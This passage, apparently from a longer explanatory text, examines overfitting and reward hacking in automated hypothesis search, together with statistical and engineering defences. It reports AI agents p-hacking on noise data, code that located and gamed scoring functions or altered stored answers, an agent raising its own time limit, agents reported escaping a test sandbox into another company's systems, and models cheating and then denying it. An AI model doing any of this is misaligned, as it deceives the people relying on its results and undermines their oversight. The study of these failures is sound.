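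Now suppose a program tries $K$ independent noise predictors and keeps the one with the highest correlation. The chance that a bell-shaped quantity lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its average is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so about $Ke^{-z^2/2}$ of the predictors get that far. The best one lies near the point where this number falls to 1, which is $z=\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ turns this into a correlation:

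$$r_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}$$

Petersen and colleagues scored 2 million formulas in each run. With that many independent candidates and 100 measurements, the best correlation is about 0.49, so the best candidate accounts for 24% of the variation in measurements it has no connection with. The approximation $e^{-z^2/2}$ gives a slightly higher correlation, about 0.54, because it overstates the chance of an extreme value.

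The table gives the same estimate for other searches.

| Measurements | 20,000 candidates | 2 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Formulas in a real search are not independent. If $x^2$ happens to match the noise, $x^2+0.1x$ nearly does too, so 2 million formulas might amount to only 20,000 independent tries. That would lower the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.45, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, and it is far more sensitive to the number of measurements.

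The risk is therefore greatest with small datasets. For 20 measurements, as in the Nguyen datasets, the estimate gives 1.2, which is impossible, and the exact distribution gives about 0.88. The problem did not affect the main Nguyen tests because their data had no noise.

### Part merit, part luck

Most searches include some good hypotheses as well as lucky ones. Let each hypothesis have a merit $M$, meaning how well it would do on unlimited new data, and let its score be

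$$S=M+E$$

where $E$ is the error that this particular dataset adds. Suppose merit and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add up, so the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The best score is therefore near $1.41\times4.86=6.9$.

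Merit and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so a hypothesis that scores 6.9 has the same expected amount of each. The two amounts have to add up to 6.9, which makes the expected merit about 3.4. If the spreads differ, the expected merit is

$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_E^2}\,S$$

If the evaluator is noisier, with errors that spread three times as widely as the merits, the best score rises to about 15.4, but the expected merit of the hypothesis with that score falls to 1.5.

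Choosing by score still helps in both cases, since a hypothesis picked at random has an average merit of 0. But the top-scoring hypothesis has less merit than its score indicates, and a better one is probably lower on the list.

The same inflation affects estimates of real effects. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, simulated small datasets in which one variable had a true effect of 0.05 and seven others had none. They used stepwise selection, a common procedure that adds and removes variables according to how significant they look. When it selected the variable with the real effect, it estimated that effect at 0.168 on average, more than three times its true size. The effect was so weak that the variable was usually selected only when noise had exaggerated it.

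### When a few errors are enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never more than a few times their usual size. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest error among a million hypotheses is then around 1,000, while the largest merit is still about 5. The search almost always picks the hypothesis with the largest error. Because error is unrelated to merit, the expected merit of the hypothesis it picks is only about 0.003.

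Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. It has four conditions:

- Merit and error are independent.
- Merit has a finite average.
- The error is heavy-tailed in a particular sense: when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- Very large merits are sufficiently rarer than very large errors.

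Under these conditions, as the required score rises without limit, the average merit of the hypotheses that reach it falls back to the average of all hypotheses, so in the limit the search does no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues also proved that expected merit instead grows without limit as the required score rises if the errors have light enough tails, such as those of a bell curve, and merit is independent of the error and has no upper limit.

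Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails for the reward models used to train language models. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

They also studied a common safeguard, penalising a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by very rarely taking an action with an enormous reward. An upper limit on the reward prevents this, and Petersen's reward cannot exceed 1. But a limit doesn't help if a fault in the evaluator gives a worthless formula the maximum reward.

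### What a learning agent adds

In these calculations the program picked its candidates without looking at earlier scores, but a learning agent moves towards whatever scored well. Petersen's training, for example, raises the probability of generating the formulas that scored in the top 5% of each batch. If a formula reached the top 5% by matching the noise, the next batch will contain more formulas like it, and some of them will match the noise even better. As training goes on, the agent finds errors in the score more and more often.

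Wahi distinguishes this repeated adaptation from keeping the best of $n$ random draws, which can shift the distribution of outputs by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 13.5 nats for 2 million draws. In practice, random drawing can only find formulas that are likely to turn up within that many tries. A trained policy can reach a far less probable formula through a series of small improvements.

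The agent in the Burgers' experiment needed about 22,000 formulas, far fewer than random drawing would. It probably also finds formulas that fit noise by chance more efficiently than random drawing does, so using $K=22{,}000$ in the estimate could understate the danger.

A search that uses its earlier results can fit noise with far fewer looks at the data than one that tries independent candidates. For example, a search might test 50 unrelated predictors against 100 measurements of noise and find that each has a correlation of around 0.08, some positive and some negative. If it reverses the sign of every predictor with a negative correlation and then adds all 50 together, the small correlations combine, and the sum has a correlation of about 0.50 with the noise. This takes 50 looks at the data and gives about the same result as the best of 2 million independent candidates.

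### Freedman's noise predictors

The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the effect in 1983 with a dataset of the same size. He generated 100 rows of random numbers, with 50 columns as predictors and one as the quantity to predict. He fitted all 50 predictors at once, kept those that looked at least slightly useful, and refitted them to the same data.

"Slightly useful" meant a p-value below 0.25. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the predictors are noise, about a quarter of them, or around 12 of the 50, should pass a threshold of 0.25.

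Freedman repeated the simulation only ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, reran it 1,000 times:

| Average over 1,000 datasets | All 50 predictors | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| p-value of the whole model | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first $R^2$ is high because the model has half as many free parameters as measurements. As the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, $R^2$ on pure noise is close to the ratio of parameters to measurements. The usual test accounts for this, and its average p-value is 0.50, as expected for noise. After the selection, the model fits less closely but looks highly significant. The second test is valid only if the 12 or so predictors were chosen before anyone saw the data. They were chosen using the data, which the test cannot detect.

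Freedman concluded that, without a clear theory in advance, standard methods lead to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". Lukacs and colleagues found that the stated uncertainty is also wrong. In their version, with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 41.9% of the time after stepwise selection. When they averaged over all 1,048,576 possible models, weighting each by how well it fitted for its number of parameters, the figure was about 96%. An agent that reports only its best-scoring formula loses this protection, even if it has stored thousands of others.

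### Agents that search until something is significant

Researchers can produce Freedman's result by hand if they try different outcomes, subgroups or time periods until one gives a p-value below 0.05, and report only that one. This is called p-hacking. With 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance that at least one is significant is 64%. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds that such a result can look reproducible, because anyone who reruns the chosen analysis will get the same answer.

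Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether AI agents also find patterns in noise. They simulated trials, with 2,000 participants, of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding", and encouraged them to explore the data and to explain that the finding was exploratory. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna on 97 of 99 datasets.

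Gunsilius and colleagues then took the analyses Luna had chosen and ran them on new data that contained no effect. The results were significant only 4% to 6% of the time. So the analyses were sound, and the false findings came from choosing them after seeing the results. Luna also found significant results in 99 of 102 datasets from three published economics studies after the researchers had made the treatment meaningless.

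Some agents tried to correct for their own search, but they chose which analyses to count after seeing the data, so the corrections did not work. In another test, Luna estimated the effect of immigration on six measures of support for welfare and reported the one with the clearest result. In its log, Luna described the extra estimates as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

In at least one experiment, a stated belief also steered the search. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data but opposing views on immigration. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report.

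The gap shrank but remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed a separate AI review for major errors. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so anyone who wants a particular answer can afford to run many of them.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna is also the model that found significance in 97 of 99 datasets with no real effect. Assigning the newer models an opinion no longer seems to change their results, but asking them for a striking result still does, and a fit reward is more like that request.

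The evidence is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in two long projects, although 7 of 11 people had expected the agent to p-hack or pick favourable results. The agents started with marketable claims but replaced them with negative results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to prefer results that supported the hypothesis mainly changed how agents reached their verdict. In 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 without the instruction, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant. This rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass without changing the threshold.

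People also direct agents to p-hack. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users at a company who asked an agent to find any seven-day period in which their product test showed a significant result, or a good reason to drop an inconvenient date. The agent sometimes did so. This kind of search used to be limited by how much time analysts had. The company now audits agents' sessions for it.

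### How held-out data wear out

The simplest remedy is to check the finished hypothesis on held-out data. The noise predictor that reached a correlation of 0.49 would reach only around 0.08 on 100 new measurements, so the check would expose it almost every time. This works however long the search was and whatever the agent did, provided that nothing about the held-out data influenced the search.

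This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 noise formulas on the same 100 held-out measurements and keeps the best. By the estimate above, the best formula will have a held-out correlation of about 0.37. Using the held-out score as a reward is worse, because the agent then learns from it and the data are no longer held out.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that even light reuse of held-out data can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 10,000 noise variables, with 10,000 data points for training and another 10,000 held out. The labels were coin flips, so no method could beat 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst used the held-out data only to confirm that a variable's correlation with the label had the same sign as in training and was not too small. The analyst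 then let the 500 strongest confirmed variables vote on each label. The vote was more than 63% accurate on both the training and held-out data, but 50% accurate on new data.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each hypothesis, it works as follows:

1. It computes the hypothesis's average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
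2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus a little random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts 1 from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single data point can influence the answers, so the analyst cannot gradually learn chance patterns in the held-out set. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the variables carried real information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

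The number of hypotheses a reusable holdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of overfitted hypotheses it can handle grows only with roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this limit and proposes a scheme that gives only yes-or-no answers. The limit on overfitted hypotheses is the one that matters for an agent rewarded for fit, because nearly all of its hypotheses may be overfitted.

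The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With the constants in the proof, checking 1,000 hypotheses to within 0.1 takes about 17 million held-out measurements, allowing for 10 overfitted hypotheses and a 5% risk of failure. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings that worked in their experiment, but no proof covers those settings. Neither version would help with the 32 measurements of the universe's expansion that Desmond used.

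### Correcting for the search

When there are too few data to hold some out for testing, a researcher can require stronger evidence instead. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of hypotheses tried. If the agent tries 2 million formulas on 100 measurements, a formula needs a correlation of about 0.52 to remain significant. This rejects most formulas that fit by chance, but it would also reject a real relationship with a correlation of 0.4. AIC and BIC don't make this correction, because their penalties depend on the number of parameters in each formula, not on how many formulas the agent scored.

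Dwork and colleagues note that correcting for multiple tests is easy when the list of hypotheses is fixed in advance. A learning agent chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier scores, so correcting for the number tried is not enough. For example, a test that ignored how the sum of 50 noise predictors was built would give it a p-value of less than 1 in 6 million. Multiplying by 51, for the 50 predictors and their sum, still gives less than 1 in 100,000.

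The correct multiplier must cover every sum that the procedure could have produced. Each of the 50 signs could have gone either way, so there are $2^{50}$ possible sums, about a million billion. After multiplying by that number, the result is no longer significant. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in general, if the answers an analyst has received from the data take $k$ bits to write down, the chance of a false result can grow by a factor of up to $2^k$. An agent's millions of scores take far more bits to write down than any dataset could make up for, so the rule gives no useful guarantee.

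Gunsilius and colleagues avoid counting altogether. They run the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsamples of the data and divide these into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported $p$, and the rest. They then rerun the agent from scratch on subsamples of both kinds and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so with frequency $a_1$ on the favourable subsamples and $a_0$ on the others, the corrected p-value is

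$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$$

If an agent ignores the results, $a_1=a_0$ and the correction barely changes its p-value. In the immigration test, Luna chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The correction therefore raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, and the result remained significant. On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction cut Luna's rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%.

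The correction needed 640 reruns per analysis to achieve this. It also misses some real effects. It detected a modest one in 49.5% of trials, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 78.8%. The correction also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often. The agent never did so in 19 of the 99 trials with no effect, and an agent that searches billions of formulas might hardly ever repeat one.

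Early stopping takes fewer resources. It ends the search when the score on a separate dataset stops improving, before the policy has concentrated on errors. This does little to prevent chance matches, because cutting a search from 2 million candidates to 20,000 lowers the highest correlation found in noise only from 0.54 to 0.45. It works better when a learning agent finds real patterns before it fits noise, but that order isn't guaranteed. Dwork and colleagues also count each check on whether to stop as a use of the held-out data.

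### When the danger is small

Overfitting is probably a minor problem in the many equation searches that use plenty of data and allow only short formulas. With 10 symbols to choose from, there are about 10 billion sequences of up to 10 symbols. By the estimate above, the best noise correlation among all of them is about 0.07 with 10,000 measurements. This limit holds however cleverly the agent searches and however often it reuses the data, because the agent cannot do better than the best formula in the space. Dwork and colleagues also point out that adaptive choice does no harm if the data are sufficient for every hypothesis in a limited class.

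The argument depends on the length of the hypothesis as well as the amount of data. Dwork's coin-flip experiment had 10,000 held-out points and still found a false pattern, because a vote among 500 variables is a very long hypothesis. Fitted constants also add length, since a constant given to three digits has about a thousand possible values. With only 100 measurements, even the 10-symbol formulas could reach a correlation of around 0.68 with noise.

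The measurements also have to be independent. The survey in the immigration test covered 154,921 people, but they lived in only 46 countries, and the immigration level was the same for everyone in a country at a given time. For a question about immigration levels, the effective sample size is much closer to 46 than to 154,921.

More data don't make false findings rarer if the reward is for significance. The smallest correlation that counts as significant falls as the dataset grows, from about 0.20 with 100 measurements to 0.04 with 2,000. Luna's trials had 2,000 participants each, which kept its false effects small but did not make them rare. A person who looks at the size of such an effect would often see that it hardly matters, but an agent rewarded for a low p-value has no incentive to check.

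## Exploiting the scoring program

Freedman's noise predictors fit chance patterns in one dataset, so they would have failed on new data. A fault in the evaluator can raise a score without any such pattern. The agent may then get the maximum score for a formula that ignores the measurements, and it will get that score again on held-out data if the same evaluator scores it. Detecting the fault requires a second, independently written evaluator.

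### How a wrong formula gets full marks

Suppose an evaluator has ten measurements, at $x=1,2,\dots,10$, and the agent proposes the formula $c+\sqrt{x-10}$. The square root has no real value below $x=10$, so the computer returns "not a number" for the first nine points. If the evaluator leaves those points out of its average error, setting $c$ equal to the last measurement makes the error zero. Petersen and colleagues avoided this by giving a reward of 0 to any formula that failed to compute.

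Complex numbers can cause a similar fault. The square of an imaginary residual is negative, so residuals of 3 and $3i$ have squares of 9 and −9. If an evaluator adds these squares without checking that the residuals are real, it gets a total error of zero and reports a perfect fit.

Test data can also leak into a hypothesis. The dataset may contain a column calculated from the quantity the agent has to predict. In daily records, for example, a smoothed value for Monday may include Tuesday's measurement. The agent's code may also be able to open the file with the held-out values. In either case, the hypothesis scores well on the held-out data and fails only when someone uses it to predict measurements that haven't been made yet.

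A faulty complexity penalty lets a formula memorise the answers. Take the measurements 0.314, 0.271 and 0.577, and write their digits one after another in a single constant, $c=0.314271577$. The formula

$$y_k=\text{frac}\left(1000^{\,k-1}c\right)$$

where frac keeps only the digits after the decimal point, gives all three measurements to within 0.001. AIC and BIC charge it for one free parameter, however many digits the constant has. A standard computer number holds about 16 digits, enough for five such measurements, and SR-Scientist's equations could contain ten constants. Description length removes the advantage, because it charges about 2.3 nats for each digit. New data would expose this formula too, unless the agent had access to the held-out values and stored those as well.

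### Programs that found the scoring code

A language-model agent often writes its hypothesis as a program that the evaluator has to run, so the hypothesis can interfere with the scoring.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared ways of organising a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier attempts. One task was to write a scheduling program that moves data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score was $1/(1+\text{cost})$, with the cost in dollars. Sound programs stopped improving at a score of about 0.01, or a cost of about $99. Unsound programs scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below $66.

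When Sakarvadia and colleagues read the programs, they found that some contained no real scheduling method. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash had written code that searched the running software for the scoring functions, so it could try different answers on them and return the best-scoring one. Some of the low costs may have been real within the simulation, but the program would be of little use outside the test, where there is no scoring program.

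*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, many of them first-hand. One is about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores their output. One task was to build the largest possible set of grid points with no three on a line. FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to a known bound for this problem.

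FunSearch also produced programs that exploited the evaluator. According to Alex Novikov, one of its developers, some altered their own inputs, and some returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real numbers. FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov suspects that hypotheses written as code are more prone to such exploits than more restricted kinds. The account gives no figures for how common the exploits were.

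The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had a two-hour limit for running code. After one experiment hit the limit, the system edited its own code to raise it to four hours. Such a change makes comparisons unfair when hypotheses are supposed to get equal computing time, though it doesn't create a false fit.

In the most serious case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

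### Simulators and laboratories

If an evaluator uses a slow simulator, a neural network trained to imitate the simulator can replace it. The agent can then exploit the network's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which did not work in the actual game. An agent looking for a theory of turbulence could similarly exploit errors in a neural imitation of a fluid.

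Using real equipment avoids the errors of a simulator, but a search can still find unintended ways to score well. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors, which normally set the frequency. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the evaluator sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, about 50 cycles, and the signals looked steady enough over that time.

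In another case, the evaluator measured the right thing but didn't account for strain on the equipment. Researchers trained an agent to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds. It did so partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again, so the researchers removed those coils from the agent's actions and retrained it. The new agent also controlled the plasma.

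### Does it take reinforcement learning?

In the cloud-scheduling task and in FunSearch, the searches produced exploits just by keeping high-scoring programs and showing them to the language model again, without training the model further. Bird and Layzell's search used no learned policy.

Wahi compares three ways of optimising a score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. In one example, from a commercial system that looked for defects, automatically revising the prompt led the model to use vocabulary that the judge, another language model, was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

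Selection can find only exploits that the model is likely to produce in the available tries, while training can reach rarer ones in small steps. The same difference applies to formulas that fit noise.

A prompt has no such simple limit, because one added line can greatly change a model's behaviour. A bad instruction also affects every later answer. However, a person can read and delete it, whereas behaviour stored in a network's weights is much harder to find and remove. Wahi's comparison draws on mathematics and published cases and includes no new experiments with language models.

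In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of skills. In one test that began with only three puzzles, the first model added comments naming skills that the code didn't use, and the second model copied them into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. A critic that rates scientific hypotheses could make the same mistake if it reads an agent's own account of its hypothesis.

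Reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known examples of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in leading systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. They therefore rewrote a classic set of reinforcement learning safety tests as text, so that researchers can run them on language-model agents.

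### Is cheating becoming rarer?

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found less hacking as their agents improved. They started with a simple research agent and had another agent propose 99 rewrites of its code over eight days. Their program kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's score on hidden data, and seven did. The language model inside the agent stayed the same.

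Srikanth and colleagues then measured hacking on a different kind of task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers put the programs into the training of whole neural networks and checked how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 tests, an agent from midway through the run in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. An agent that people had developed over two years also hacked it in 39%.

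That is roughly 21, 15 and 12 tests, so the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only about three tests. A speed-up that vanishes in real use may also be an honest mistake. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the decline. A reminder in the final agent's prompts that hidden data would decide the score may have helped. A new rule against picking lucky high scores did not help, because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

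The largest differences between models come from a test that the AI safety company Gray Swan published on December 1, 2026, as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

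Gray Swan counts more than score tampering as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was using. The results show that capable agents don't inevitably cheat at a high rate, but they compare developers at only one point in time, so they don't establish a trend.

The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and reported the results in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A scientist therefore can't rely on an agent's account of how it got its result.

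A low cheating rate in a test may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test environment, saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

This was a quick study of one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a broader set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same rate. These rates evidently depend a good deal on the test.

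### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The most direct defence is to run the hypothesis and the evaluator on separate machines:

1. The first machine runs the hypothesis and holds only the inputs, such as times or temperatures.
2. The hypothesis returns one prediction for each input.
3. The second machine, which holds the measurements, rejects anything that is not an ordinary finite number.
4. It computes the score and sends back nothing else.

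Isolating the evaluator would have kept FunSearch's programs away from the stored answer and the scheduling program away from the scoring functions. The format check would also have caught the square-root formula. Isolation doesn't help if the inputs contain leaked data or if the evaluator leaves out something important, such as the strain on the reactor. It also slows an agent's work, because the agent can no longer see detailed error messages that would help it fix mistakes.

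Srikanth and colleagues report an ambiguous case. One of their scoring scripts crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. A rewrite of the agent added a patch that prevented this, and the researchers note that their system fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. The fix was useful, but it probably also raised the agent's score. The access an agent needs to repair an evaluator may also let it damage one.

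### Checks the agent doesn't see

A hidden check tests the hypothesis without affecting the reward. Srikanth and colleagues' agents saw one score while they worked, but a different, private score determined which agents survived. The graphics-chip test went further by measuring the actual goal, faster training, instead of a proxy.

A hidden check on an equation might cover its units, its behaviour at extreme values, or its score from a second evaluator. The formula for Kepler's planets that levelled off at 40 years would have failed the check on extreme values.

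Each check takes expertise to design and computing time to run. Like held-out data, it loses value if its results start to guide the search. Checks can also be hard to interpret. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions inaccurately, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

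### Scores that are too good

Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with the cloud-scheduling exploits by discarding every program that scored above 0.015. This takes little computation, but it misses any exploit that scores lower. They also applied the limit after the search. By then, the faulty programs had used up computing time, and later programs could have been based on them.

In many scientific problems, measurement error limits how closely a correct formula should fit the data. With 100 measurements and 2 free parameters, a correct formula should have a chi-squared of about 98, give or take 14. A value below 50 would be very unlikely unless the error bars were too large, so the evaluator could stop raising the reward well before chi-squared falls that low and flag the formula for a person to examine. This catches some overfitting and some exploits, but it requires reliable error bars.

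A ceiling based on what experts think possible is riskier. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. Krenn allowed it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three linked states, and expected at most $3\times3=9$ dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with 10.

After days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor traced the extra dimension to a real effect. The program had arranged the light paths so that nobody could tell which source had produced the photons, and this uncertainty added another state. The technique dated from the early 1990s, but nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement, and it later led to new experiments. A ceiling of 9 would have excluded the discovery, so a surprising score is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof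 of an error.

### Training against many plausible rewards

The defences so far try to protect one evaluator. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the agent to do well under the worst of many rewards the designer might have meant. It starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ under that policy.

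Let $P$ be the proxy, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. On the same scale, the true reward has the form

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$$

where $U$ is everything the proxy misses. Under the reference policy, $U$ also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with $P$. Nothing else about it is known.

A new policy $\pi$ gets $r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ from the first part of the reward. What it gets from $U$ depends on how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy. To measure this, let $L$ be how many times as often the new policy takes a given action in a given state. The total movement, $\chi^2$, is the average of $(L-1)^2$ under the reference policy. Of this total, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2$ is movement in the direction of the proxy, which the first part already covers. In the worst case, $U$ penalises all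 the rest, so the policy can count on a return of only

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}$$

Training maximises this quantity. Suppose a policy raises the average proxy reward by 1 and has a $\chi^2$ of 5. With $r=0.9$, the true reward is sure to rise by at least 0.03. With $r=0.5$, it could fall by 1.23, so training would produce a policy closer to the reference.

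Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management, a toy tomato-watering problem, and the training of a language model on human preferences. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises all movement away from the reference policy. The new method had better worst-case returns in every test and stayed competitive on the true reward. The true-reward result matters more, because the method is trained to improve worst-case returns.

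A variant assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It did best when the assumption held, but its performance declined when the true reward included features that were absent from training. The original version's performance hardly declined in that case.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. A low $r$ can make the agent too cautious.

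The reference policy is a bigger obstacle for scientific discovery. If the reference policy never takes an action, the correlation places no limit on how bad that action could be, so the method steers the agent away from it. This protects against unfamiliar exploits, but it also discourages new theories, which the reference policy would rarely or never produce. The method would probably suit small improvements to existing models better than a search for something new. None of the five tests involved generating hypotheses.

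### Why science may be easier to protect

Dharna and colleagues argue that science has unusually good ways to correct a false result: independent replication, mathematical proof, experiment and expert scrutiny. A result that fails one of these is invalid, even if it scored well. In FunSearch's problem, for example, anyone can check whether three points in a proposed set lie on a line. Testing the circuit with an oscilloscope likewise showed that its near-perfect score was misleading.

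An agent can also learn to exploit the checks that science relies on, such as a laboratory, a proof checker or peer review. These checks are also too slow to keep up with a fast search. Krenn and his supervisor needed days to understand one surprising design, while the AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers in a week. Somebody has to decide which results to check properly, and choosing them by score would put the exploits near the top of the list.

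## Testing proposals with new experiments and formal checks

A new experiment can decide between hypotheses that fit the existing data equally well, if the hypotheses predict different results for it. A scientist can also compare a hypothesis with established theory, which requires no new measurements.

### Measuring where formulas disagree

A chemist is studying how fast an enzyme turns one substance into another. Two formulas for the speed $v$ at concentration $s$ fit the results so far:

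$$v_A=\frac{10s}{5+s}\qquad\qquad v_B=1.7\,s^{0.7}$$

Formula A levels off at 10, while formula B keeps rising. The chemist has measured speeds only at concentrations between 1 and 4, each with an error bar of 0.2.

| Concentration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 1.67 | 2.86 | 3.75 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| Formula B | 1.70 | 2.76 | 3.67 | 4.49 | 8.52 | 13.84 |
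| Gap | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.85 | 5.84 |

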